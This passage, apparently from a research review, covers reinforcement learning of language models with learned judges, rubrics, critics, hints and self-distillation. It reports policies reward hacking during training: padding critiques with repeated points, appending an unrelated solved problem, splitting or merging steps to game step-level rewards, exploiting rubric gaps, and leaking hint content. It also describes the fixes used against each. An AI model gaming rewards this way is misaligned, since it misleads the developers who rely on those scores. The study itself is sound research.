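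In longer runs, the judge learned to repeat itself. Its responses became very long and its reward for matching rose, but its verdicts got worse. Suppose a judge makes four points, one of which matches one of the person's two. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the judge repeats the matching point three more times and the comparison counts every copy, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53, just above the 0.5 needed for credit. In response, Wang, Wang and colleagues told the model that makes the comparison to check for repeated arguments first.

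With that fix, the reward for matching improved the judge. Its scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4%, compared with 61.6% when training rewarded only the verdict. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which does not match its seven scores.) The researchers also trained one policy against each judge for 100 steps. In comparisons by four other models, the policy trained with the improved judge won 52% of the time and lost 39%, and its responses were shorter. A hundred steps may be too few for a policy to find the judge's weaknesses.

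Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques in a way that makes repetition useless. From 12,000 human critiques, a model learns to list the key points that a sound critique of a given pair should cover. A verifier then marks each key point as matched (m), missing (u) or incorrect (e), and the critique scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that matches two of four key points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. Repeating a point doesn't raise the score, because the formula counts key points on the list, not statements in the critique. But the formula also ignores statements that match no key point, so a judge could still raise its score by making many points to increase its chance of covering more of the list.

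EnGRICH also gives the judge this feedback as text. When every verdict in a group is wrong, the judge reads the key points and the verifier's marks, then tries again. The prompt withholds the preferred response so that the judge cannot simply switch its verdict. The training program keeps the new critique only if its verdict is correct. The full method improved both starting models' accuracy on all seven benchmarks that Li, Wang and colleagues tried.

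### Three exploits against a judge of reasoning steps

A judge that marks each step of a solution gives a policy more to exploit, because the training program has to combine many marks into one reward. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained such judges without an answer key. A larger model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority vote on each step became its label. When they used the judges to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy learned three exploits.

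The first exploit was to append a second problem. One task asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop for coffee, and the answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then added an unrelated problem about multiplying a matrix by −1/2 and solved it correctly. The judge gave the response full marks. With judges that marked each step of a solution, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition mathematics fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues fixed this by accepting only responses with exactly one final answer and nothing after it.

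The second exploit was to add steps. One version of the reward was

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the judge accepts the solution, otherwise 0).

A rejected solution with two bad steps out of five earns 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24. If the policy splits the three good steps into 18, the same solution earns 0.4 × 18/20 = 0.36. In one of the paper's examples, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270, as the policy spread simple additions over several lines.

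The third was to put the entire solution into one step. The policy learned this under another version of the reward, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so each of ten correct steps earned 0.1, while a single correct step earned 1.

Rahman and colleagues also tried using a majority vote directly as the reward, treating the most common of 16 answers as correct. This worked about as well as an answer key at first, but performance collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

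A learned judge could still outperform an answer key. The best judge explained its mark for each step, but the reward used only its final verdict and the format rule. The policy trained on this reward averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when trained on known answers. Some of these tests are small, but the lead was similar, at 3.7 points, when Rahman and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem. So a learned judge can be a good reward for mathematics once developers have blocked the exploits they know about. However, the format rule was necessary, and the researchers learned which rule they needed by watching runs fail.

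### Gaps in rubrics

When a rubric sets the reward, the reward is usually the share of criteria that a response meets. This makes the judgement easier to inspect, but a policy can exploit whatever the rubric leaves out. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital gives it full marks. Vague criteria can also reward wrong answers. For example, if a criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't state what a correct one contains, a wrong definition may meet it.

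Their method, RubricArmor, looks for these gaps before the policy is trained. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms the defect. A third revises the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a fourth checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

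Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which the better response was known. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question identified the better response 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Longer rubrics do not explain the improvement, because the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. Using concrete bad responses also helped, as accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model just described possible defects.

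The benefit in reinforcement learning was smaller. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | Best rival | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

Policies often exploit rubrics by writing longer answers with heavier formatting, so the lead that remains after adjusting for length is indirect evidence of less hacking. But a policy in training makes far more attempts than an attacker can in seven rounds, and may find gaps the attacker missed.

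### Training the critic alongside the policy

RubricArmor's rubrics stay fixed once the policy starts training, whereas the critic in *RLAC* (2025) keeps learning. The policy writes a biography or a program, and the critic names one likely fault, such as a wrong date or an input that the program will mishandle. An outside validator then checks only that point. The critic earns 1 and the policy 0 if the fault is real, and the rewards are swapped if it isn't. A response meets all its requirements only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so one check can replace many if the critic is good enough.

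On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 91.5% before training. It reached 92.1% with a fixed critic and 93.3% with one that trained alongside it. The gap between the critics is only two problems, which is weak evidence by itself.

The critics' success at finding errors is more informative. Over three rounds, the share of test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the fixed critic but stayed above 39% for the trained critic. Better programs would lower this share for any critic, but the trained critic faced the better programs and still found errors. The fixed critic's later tests were mostly small variations on its earlier ones.

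In another experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote biographies of eight sentences.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained alongside | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Random answers from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

With the fixed critic, the policy had the highest share of correct facts, partly because it stated fewer facts, much like the vague news summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. With the trained critic, the policy stated more correct facts than before training and far fewer wrong ones. When the validator's answers were random, the policy ended slightly worse than it started, so the method needs accurate checks as well as a critic that keeps learning.

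### How far a check protects a learned score

Where no validator can settle each point, a developer can still make part of the reward depend on a check. HERO and H2R both use correctness to limit what a learned score can earn. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a 2026 model that simulates software environments such as terminals and websites, also combined rubrics with fixed rules in its reward, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports. For their judge, Wang, Wang and colleagues set the reward to

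wrong verdict: 0

right verdict: 1 + λ × (1 if the critique matches the human one, otherwise 0).

The judge therefore gets no reward for a well-matched critique that reaches the wrong verdict. Without this rule, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and progress stalled late in training. The rule offers less protection here than in mathematics, because guessing gives the right verdict half the time. The verdict must also match people's choices, which have their own biases.

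GRPO's advantage calculation weakens the rule further. Suppose all eight verdicts in a group are right, only one critique matches the human one, and λ = 0.2. The rewards are one 1.2 and seven 1.0s. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the matching critique has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if its verdict were the only right one in the group. As with HERO's α, a smaller λ would not change this. In such groups the learned comparison determines the whole update, which may be why the judge could learn to repeat itself even though wrong verdicts earned nothing. EnGRICH subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the same critique would have an advantage of only +0.175, and a smaller λ would reduce it further.

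## Whether gains remain when the help is removed

People use trained models without hints, critiques or solutions, so help during training is worthwhile only if the policy later does better alone. Much of the benefit disappears when the help is removed. Showing a policy the opening of a solution can raise its success rate on hard problems several-fold, but policies trained with hints typically gain only one to three points over GRPO when tested without them. Several groups have tried to measure and reduce this loss.

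### How much a correct attempt owes to its hint

HiLL, a method from Xia and colleagues, trains the hint writer alongside the policy. When all eight of the policy's attempts at a problem fail, the hint writer uses one of them and a reference solution to write four hints. The policy makes eight new attempts with each hint. The attempts made with the best hint replace the failed group in the policy's update, and the rewards of all four hints train the hint writer.

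To compare hints, the method measures hint reliance. For a single attempt this is

reliance = log P(attempt given problem and hint) − log P(attempt given problem alone).

A reliance of 0 means that the policy was equally likely to write the attempt without the hint. A reliance of 1 means that the hint made it about 2.7 times as likely. Let ρ be the average reliance of the correct attempts made with the hint, p_h the success rate with the hint, and p the success rate without it. The probability of a correct attempt is the success rate times that attempt's share of all successes. Taking the ratio with and without the hint, then the logarithm, then the average gives

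ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL(correct attempts with the hint ‖ correct attempts without it).

KL divergence is never negative, so

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ).

If the policy succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ = 1, it must succeed at least 18% of the time without the hint. If ρ = 5, this minimum falls to 0.3%.

Suppose a policy solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 half the time when given either the hint "try factoring the left-hand side" or a hint that does the factoring. The first hint raises the probability that the policy starts to factor from 0.3 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The reliance is therefore log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, and p, the success rate without the hint, is at least 0.19. The second hint raises the probability of writing (x − 2)(x − 3) from 0.02 to 0.99. The reliance is then 3.9, and the bound guarantees a success rate of only 1% without the hint.

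The bound applies only to the policy before the update, which both p and p_h describe. Low reliance proves that the policy could already sometimes solve the problem without the hint, but not that training on the hinted attempts will raise p. Low reliance is also impossible on the hardest problems. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a hint raises that to one in two, ρ must be at least log 500, or about 6.2. Guide's exact correction has a similar limit, since it too favours problems that the policy can nearly solve.

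In practice, HiLL divides each attempt's reliance by its number of tokens, so that long solutions don't score badly just for being long. The normalised figure can rank hints, but it can't show that success will carry over, because the guarantee depends on total reliance. For example, a solution of 1,000 tokens with a reliance of 0.02 per token has a total reliance of 20, and with p_h = 0.5 the lower bound on p is only one in a billion.

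The reward for a hint is

s(p_h; 8) × e^(−reliance per token / 0.3),

where s is the chance of a mixed group and any negative reliance counts as zero. In one of the paper's examples, a segment slides along the x-axis and the task is to find the path of a moving intersection point. HiLL's hint, in 18 words, suggests introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and one attempt in eight succeeded. A hint writer trained without the reliance term wrote 108 words that set up the coordinates and equations, and three attempts in eight succeeded. The chances of a mixed group are 0.66 and 0.98, so the long hint would win on that basis alone. With the full reward, the short hint wins if its reliance per token is lower by at least 0.12.

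Averaging over tokens can also hide copying. In another example, the problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is 25, and HiLL's hint ends with "a result just above 25". If such a hint raised the probability of the final number from 2% to 90% in a 1,000-token solution, it would add only 0.004 to the reliance per token. HiLL has a separate rule against hints that reveal the answer, but the rule did not prevent this one.

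The reliance term still improved accuracy. All the scores below come from tests without hints.

| Model and tests | GRPO | SAGE | HiLL without the reliance term | HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 21.9% | 23.9% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 41.1% | 42.3% | 42.7% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, other subjects | 47.4% | 48.6% | 49.2% | 51.0% |

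About half of HiLL's lead over GRPO in mathematics with the Qwen model comes from the reliance term. Xia and colleagues took the GRPO and SAGE scores from Liao and colleagues' paper and reported the best of HiLL's checkpoints, so the most reliable comparison is between HiLL with and without the term. During training, reliance climbed steadily without the term and stayed low with it, which fits the difference in scores.

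### When hinted attempts take over the update

HiLL updates the policy on the problem with the hint attached. Over a long training run, this can lead to what *Teach to Learn* calls hinted reward shift, in which the policy improves more at solving problems with hints than without them. This happens because, on problems where every attempt without a hint fails, attempts with a hint can keep producing a mixture of successes and failures, so much of the update comes from hinted attempts.

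The experimenters compared the gradients from attempts with and without hints, meaning the directions in which each would change the parameters of Qwen3-8B. If two gradients meet at an angle θ, a small step along one improves the other's objective in proportion to cos θ. Over the first 50 steps the angle was often close to 90°, where the cosine is zero, so a small step that improved attempts with hints would bring almost no improvement without them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because gradients estimated from a few rollouts are noisy. In a model with billions of parameters, even two noisy estimates of the same direction can be nearly perpendicular.

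The accuracy curves are more convincing. Accuracy on problems without hints rose quickly and later fell when training used several hints for each failed problem, but rose more slowly and kept rising when it used only one. Hints therefore seem most useful early, when the policy learns little from attempts without them.

The proposed remedy, HATCH, multiplies the advantages of hinted attempts by a weight that shrinks as the policy improves:

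weight = κ × (u / (u + m))^γ, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here u is the recent share of problems whose plain attempts all fail, m is the share where some plain attempts succeed and others fail, and κ and γ are constants. The best value of γ in the experiments was 5. With that value, and κ = 1 for illustration, hinted attempts get a weight of 0.24 when u = 60% and m = 20%, which drops to 0.004 once u falls to 20% and m rises to 40%.

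In HATCH, the policy also writes its own hints from reference solutions and learns from how well they work. The update for writing hints sometimes opposes the update for solving problems, so the method removes the opposing part. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on nine mathematics tests, again without hints.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no hints | 47.6% |
| HiLL | 49.4% |
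| HATCH, constant weight on hinted attempts | 45.0% |
| HATCH, weight reduced linearly over time | 48.3% |
| HATCH, weight reduced exponentially in stages | 51.3% |
| HATCH, opposing updates left in | 51.9% |
| HATCH | 53.8% |

With a constant weight, hints left the policy worse than ordinary training did. HiLL avoided that result, perhaps because it keeps only one group of hinted attempts per failed problem, while HATCH keeps four. HATCH leads GRPO by four to five points on each of the three largest tests, so its lead does not depend on small competition tests. The gain was smaller with weaker models, at 3.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.7 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

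The comparison is also an independent test of HiLL, which beat GRPO by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 points in Xia and colleagues' own experiment with Qwen2.5-7B.

### Measuring how well the policy absorbs a hint

*Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which hints gave away part of the solution, and the reward rose rapidly while accuracy on MATH-500 barely moved. A developer who watches only the training reward may miss this gap.

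They propose a measure called affinity. For each token, they take the ratio between its probability under the policy being updated and its probability under the policy that wrote the attempt. When the update uses the plain problem, a token that was likely only because of the hint can have a ratio far from 1, and clipping then removes it from the update. Affinity is

U × e^(−2V/δ),

where U is the share of the total advantage, ignoring signs, on tokens whose log ratio lies between −δ and δ, and V is the spread of the log ratios among those tokens. With δ = 0.2, U = 0.9 and V = 0.04, affinity is 0.60. With U = 0.2 and V = 0.1, it is only 0.07. In the experiments, U fell to about 0.2 for methods that revealed solution content.

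When every sampled answer in a group is wrong, HINT gives the model an abstract strategy, then computes the update on the problem without the hint. It multiplies each hinted group's update by a power of the group's affinity, a measure of how well the group fits the policy, so groups that fit badly count for less. On four mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.9% with both GRPO and BREAD, a method that shows the model the openings of solutions. Abstract hints alone raised the average to 42.1%, and weighting by affinity raised it to 42.9%, so most of the gain came from the kind of hint.

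Affinity helps identify updates that clipping will mostly discard, but a high value does not mean that the policy has learned anything, because a policy could raise its affinity by hardly changing. Wang and colleagues therefore treat affinity as a constant when they compute the update, so that training cannot increase it directly.

### A better teacher can produce a worse student

Self-distillation appears to avoid the mismatch because the student sees only the problem, while the teacher also sees the privileged information. If the teacher solves more problems than the student, imitating the teacher should help.

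As Agrawal and colleagues proved, however, an SDPO-style step can lower the student's average reward even when the teacher's is higher. SDPO minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher). For a small step of size η, the change in average reward is approximately

−η × Cov(reward, log(student's probability / teacher's probability)),

where Cov is the covariance over the student's responses. The student improves only if the responses that it gives more often than the teacher tend to be worse ones. In the earlier example with excellent, mediocre and bad responses, the student gave the mediocre one far more often than the teacher, although it was better than the student's average. The covariance was about +0.22, so the reward fell.

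The alternative, DistIL, minimises the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which is −Σ (teacher's probability) × log(student's probability). A small step of size η then changes the student's average reward by about η times the teacher's average reward minus the student's, so a better teacher improves the student. This guarantee assumes that the student can represent the change and that the texts on which the teacher guides it stay fixed during the step.

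The objection applies more to SDPO than to self-distillation in general. With a fixed teacher, the forward KL divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so minimising either gives the same guarantee. On-policy self-distillation with worked solutions (OPSD) usually minimises forward KL with a cap on each term. The cap removes the exact guarantee, but Agrawal and colleagues' counterexample does not show that this version fails.

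DistIL also adds the average later disagreement between teacher and student to the training signal for each earlier token. SDPO and OPSD compare the two at each token separately, without accounting for how an early choice determines where they will disagree later. In a two-step problem designed to show the difference, the student's reward is 1/3 with separate comparisons and 2/5 with DistIL's full calculation, which steers the student away from a first choice after which it cannot match the teacher. That choice earned no reward in the example. If it had been the rewarded one, the same shift would have lowered the reward from 1/3 to 1/5, so the example shows that separate comparisons can lose reward, but not that they generally do.

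Agrawal and colleagues tested the methods on 738 very hard mathematics problems with worked solutions. GRPO left the models unchanged because no attempt succeeded. Across five tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 55.8% before training, 57.1% with OPSD and 58.5% with DistIL. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 66.4%, 67.4% and 68.0%. The results come from the best checkpoint in the first 100 steps. They show that models can improve on problems given without help, but not how much of the improvement came from the solutions.

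### Students that cite a solution they never saw

A worked solution can help the teacher a great deal and still harm the student. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct three forms of help on 725 competition problems. They then used each form in OPSD and tested the students on AIME 2025 without the help.

| Teacher's help | Problems the teacher solved within eight attempts | Student's score on AIME 2025 |
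|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 76.4% | 66% |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

Every form of help improved the teacher but made the student worse. Some students also wrote phrases such as "the given solution" during the test, although they had seen only the question. They had picked up the teacher's way of writing without having the information it relied on. In the example about primes, the student would write "as the hint says, 1 is not a prime" without having been given a hint, and it may have learned to consult a hint instead of the definition.

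The loss of accuracy is less certain than the leakage, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, OPSD raised the same model's accuracy on the same test from 50.3% to 51.5%, averaged over several attempts per problem. They used harder training problems and reported the best checkpoint, and either choice could explain why accuracy rose rather than fell.

Du and colleagues also examined where the teacher and student disagreed. About 3% of tokens accounted for 52% of the total disagreement. To see why the teacher disagreed at the largest of these points, they let it continue for a few words, this time with an outline of the solution as help. Within 16 tokens, 64 continuations contained a recognisable correction, while 507 explicitly mentioned the private outline. Large disagreements were therefore much more often a sign of leakage than of a mistake by the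 student.

Their remedy limits both what the teacher sees and how much the student learns from it. The teacher sees the solution steps that the student has already reached, plus the next ones that follow from them. Where the two disagree strongly, the method measures how surprising the student finds the teacher's continuation, as an average negative log-probability L, and weights the token by

(L/β) × e^(1 − L/β).

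The weight is 1 when L = β and approaches zero for continuations that are obvious to the student or very unlikely without the private information. An audit labelled 91% of continuations with L of 4 or more as leakage. Across four competitions, the trained model solved an average of 72.5% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 65.8% for OPSD, a difference of about eight problems out of 120.

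Leakage can also be implicit. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, describes how a teacher that has been given the answer assigns less probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". These words often mark the points where a model reconsiders its approach, and the student learns to skip them. The review recounts an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its success rate within 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The student became more reliable on problems it could already solve but lost some of its less common routes to an answer.

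Robert and Qader borrow a rule from robotics, where researchers had already met the same difficulty. Privileged information is safe if the student can infer its equivalent from what it will see in use. An agent that knows the exact position of every car can teach one that has only a camera, because the positions are visible in the image. A bare final answer is the opposite case, because the student can recover it only by solving the problem.

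### Training with and without the solution

When a student improves after learning from a teacher that has a worked solution, the solution may not be the cause. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this by giving some teachers the solution and others only the problem. They used Qwen3 models of three sizes, which have an optional thinking mode in which the model writes a long block of reasoning before its answer.

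The teachers clearly used the solutions. With thinking on, they solved many more of the problems that the model had failed 12 times, and they recovered more often when asked to continue from a student's mistake.

| | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher on hard problems, without and with the solution | 2.9% / 40.5% | 1.1% / 64.2% | 0.0% / 58.6% |
| Teacher continuing from a mistake, without and with the solution | 48.5% / 74.5% | 66.0% / 88.5% | 63.0% / 88.5% |
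| Student's lead when its teacher had only the problem | 1.4 points | 15.2 points | 8.6 points |

The last row compares students after 100 training steps. Their teachers had thinking on, while the students wrote and were tested with thinking off. Students whose teachers did not have the solution did better at all three model sizes, though the difference for the smallest model was within the margin of error. After 20 steps, students whose teachers had the solution were ahead by one to two points, so the result also depends on when training stops.

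A teacher given only the problem, without a worked solution, can still teach because its thinking mode changes its token probabilities. The student, with thinking off, learns to behave more like the same model with thinking on. Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage. It makes the model's existing ability available in a mode that uses less compute.

Teachers given the solution were also tested to find where its value was lost. They recognised only 13% to 26% of openings that contained an error, so they could reach the right answer without knowing where the student had gone wrong. In most settings, teacher and student disagreed roughly as much on correct attempts as on wrong ones. The solution changed the teacher's probabilities everywhere, but did not reliably shift them towards better reasoning.

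Giving the teacher and student the same thinking mode is a fairer test of the solution itself. The two then differ at the start only in that the teacher sees the solution, so any change in the student must come from the solution. With thinking on for both, standard OPSD left the students 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting accuracy after 100 steps. Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that only the solution explains, left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. Solutions can therefore produce gains that remain when they are removed, but these gains are small and depend on filtering the teacher's signal.

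### Critiques that follow the student's own attempt

The best evidence that privileged information can do more comes from a study by Kara and Ersoy, which Robert and Qader describe. A critic model copied the correct steps of the student's attempt word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, in the student's style. The teacher received this critique instead of a reference solution. Students trained this way scored 5.3 points higher than students whose teacher received the reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than students trained with GRPO.

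The probable reason is that the two kinds of help changed the teacher's probabilities at different tokens. Given a reference solution, which may use a different method, the teacher disagreed with the student at every token, including correct ones, but given the aligned critique, it disagreed only where the student had made a mistake. If a student listed the primes as 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, the critique would lower the probability of only the 1, whereas a solution that sieved the numbers from 2 to 19 would lower the probability of almost every word.

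Kara and Ersoy compared one kind of help with another, while Qiu and Agarwal compared help with no help, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. In the audit, teachers given only the problem beat teachers given a solution by 9 to 15 points at the two larger sizes. An aligned critique could therefore beat a solution by five points and still be no better than no help.

Whether the gains would be likely to remain without the critiques depends on the thinking modes of Kara and Ersoy's teacher and student. If both used the same mode, the student would have learned nothing from a teacher without help, and any improvement over the starting model would be due to the critiques. If only the teacher had thinking on, part of the lead over GRPO could be reasoning arbitrage, although the five-point lead over reference solutions would remain. Robert and Qader describe the study without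 naming the model or the mode. Critiques also differ from reference solutions because a capable critic adds its own knowledge of how to repair a step, while a reference solution is fixed in advance.

Qiu and Agarwal also ran a small experiment with feedback that more closely resembled critiques. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it, and the teacher used the instruction and the solution to write a correction. They then replaced a quarter, half or all of the OPSD updates with direct imitation of these corrections. The students learned to predict the corrections, but recovered from errors less often than students trained with OPSD alone. Imitating only corrections also lowered the average score on five competitions by 7.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for the larger one. The experiment is only weak evidence against aligned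 critiques, because it held out only 20 to 25 questions, most of which the models could already solve, and because imitating a correction differs from learning from a teacher's probabilities on the student's own attempt.

One comparison in the review includes a teacher without help. Yu and colleagues trained a weaker model from a stronger one and tested it on C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. Students scored 63.0% when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5% when it had the final answer, and 71.3% when it had hints that described each step without carrying it out. The right kind of help can therefore improve on what a teacher provides unaided, at least when the teacher is a stronger model. A similar test is missing for self-distillation. It would compare a teacher that reads an aligned critique with the same teacher given only the problem, keeping the thinking modes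 and the number of training steps the same.

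## What the extra feedback costs

Papers on hints and critiques usually plot accuracy against training steps, but steps can take different amounts of time. A step of plain GRPO only samples a group of rollouts, checks the answers and updates the policy. Anything a method adds to this makes the step longer, so accuracy can rise more per step than with plain GRPO but less per hour.

### Where the time goes

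Writing the hint is often a small part of the extra computation. In HiLL, a hint has at most 1,024 tokens, while a rollout can have 8,192. Testing the hints takes more computation. After all eight attempts at a problem fail, HiLL uses four hints to generate up to 32 more rollouts, and only eight of these are used to update the policy. To measure how much a correct rollout relies on its hint, HiLL also scores the rollout twice, with and without the hint. Scoring is faster than generating because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. HiLL also trains the hint writer, a second model with 4 billion parameters. The two models run one after the other on the same processors, which saves memory but makes each training step longer.

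Critiques can require a much larger second model. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter learner using a 235-billion-parameter critic. The critic uses only about 22 billion parameters per token, so it does roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as the learner. But all 235 billion must fit in memory, which takes about 470 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, compared with 16 gigabytes for the learner.

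Each training step covered 32 problems with eight attempts each, and every failed attempt got a critique and a second attempt. The learner solved 6% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles before training, so the first step would need about 240 critiques and 240 second attempts in addition to the 256 first attempts. At the 88% it eventually reached, a step would need only about 30 of each.

Liao and colleagues timed several methods on Qwen2.5-7B, training with each for 500 steps on the same problems. LUFFY replaces one rollout in each group with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, and Scaf-GRPO uses hints from GPT-5.2. The HiLL figures come from Xia and colleagues, who used different processors, so only the ratio to GRPO is comparable.

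| Method | Time relative to GRPO | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 (25.3 hours) | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| LUFFY | 1.2 | 41.7% | 48.6% |
| SAGE-LIGHT | 1.2 | 41.9% | 47.7% |
| Scaf-GRPO | 1.5 | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| SAGE | 2.3 | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| HiLL | 2.6 | 44.2% | 51.0% |

SAGE tries up to three levels of hint in turn, sampling a new group of attempts at each level until one succeeds. SAGE-LIGHT samples only one group, at a level chosen from the policy's success rate in the previous pass through the data. In mathematics, SAGE-LIGHT gained 0.8 points over GRPO and took about five hours longer, while SAGE gained 1.2 points and took about 33 hours longer. SAGE-LIGHT's gain was about half of SAGE's with the Llama model but less than a sixth of it with Qwen3-4B. LUFFY also added little time, but it left both of those models worse than before training.

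Extra compute cannot explain all of HiLL's lead, because the version without the reliance term tests as many hints but gains only about half as much in mathematics.

### Why the cost depends on the problems

HiLL took 2.6 times as long per training step as GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B and 3.8 times as long with Llama-3.2-3B. HiLL does extra work only when every answer in a problem's sampled group is wrong, and the weaker Llama model failed more of the same training problems.

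If f is the share of groups that are all wrong, HiLL samples an average of 8 + 32f rollouts per problem, compared with GRPO's 8. The ratio is

1 + 4f,

which gives 2.6 when f is 40% and 3.8 when it is 70%. These shares are only a rough guide to the real ones. Writing hints and training the hint writer add time that the formula leaves out, while the policy's own update takes no longer than before, because it still uses eight rollouts per problem.

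The overhead should shrink as the policy improves, and Liao and colleagues found that SAGE used fewer hints as training went on. However, with the Llama and Qwen2.5 models, responses lengthened faster under SAGE than under GRPO, which they attribute to learning from harder problems. Longer responses take more time to generate, both in later training and when people pay to use the model.

### What one success costs

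If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, it needs 100 rollouts on average for one success. With a hint that raises the rate to 13%, it needs about eight, plus the compute used to produce the hint. The short hint in HiLL's sliding-segment example raised the success rate to about this level, although this is a very rough estimate based on one success in eight attempts. Such a hint saves about 92 rollouts, so producing it could take a lot of compute and still be worthwhile.

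Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, give a general condition for when guidance beats more sampling. In their method, RGPO, the policy first makes K attempts at a problem without help. If it failed on earlier passes through the data, it also makes M guided attempts, for which it sees the opening of a reference solution and feedback on an earlier attempt. Let p be the success rate without guidance, and s the success rate with guidance after all K plain attempts have failed. The chance of at least one success is

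with guidance: 1 − (1 − p)^K × (1 − s)^M

without guidance: 1 − (1 − p)^(K + M).

Making K plain attempts and K guided ones is better than making 2K plain attempts exactly when a guided attempt's success rate, s, is greater than a plain attempt's, p, because both options include K plain attempts. If K is 4, p is 1% and s is 13%, the mix has a 45% chance of at least one success, compared with 8% for eight plain attempts.

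This result counts responses, not tokens or hours, and guided responses usually cost more. In Phan and colleagues' language experiments, a guided prompt could have 6,000 tokens and a plain one 1,024. If a guided response costs c times as much as a plain one, including its share of the hint, the same argument requires

s > 1 − (1 − p)^c,

or roughly s > c × p when p is small. At p = 1%, a hint with a 13% success rate is worthwhile until guided responses cost about 14 times as much as plain ones. At p = 10%, the limit is only about 1.3 times.

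The simple rule also assumes that guidance helps equally after every failed group. Suppose half the hints guarantee success and half mislead the model into failing every attempt, so s averages 50%. Four attempts with the same hint therefore all fail half the time. If p is 30%, four more plain attempts all fail only 24% of the time, so plain sampling is more likely to produce at least one success despite its lower average success rate.

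Over a whole training run, the advantage of guidance could be much larger. Phan and colleagues analysed a policy that chooses between one correct and one incorrect response. If p₀ is the initial success rate, the expected time to reach a given skill level grows at least in proportion to 1/p₀ with plain GRPO, but no faster than log(1/p₀) with guidance. Lowering p₀ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would therefore multiply the lower bound for GRPO by 100 but only double the upper bound for guidance. The result assumes that strong enough hints work reasonably often. The analysis also allows only one correct response, so a success with a hint is identical to a success without one, which is seldom true of real solutions.

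### Why a success with a hint is worth less

A policy may solve a problem with a hint by a route that it would hardly ever take alone. RGPO trains the policy to write such a solution in response to the plain problem, and Phan and colleagues show how far this is certain to help:

log(p after / p before) ≥ ΔL − D.

Here ΔL is the increase in the average log-probability of the guided solutions on the plain problem. D is the KL divergence between the guided solutions and the policy's own correct solutions before the update. If D is 0, the guided solutions resemble the policy's own correct solutions, and a ΔL of 3 raises a success rate of 1% to at least 20%. If D is 2, the same ΔL guarantees a success rate of only 2.7%. If D is more than ΔL, improvement is not guaranteed.

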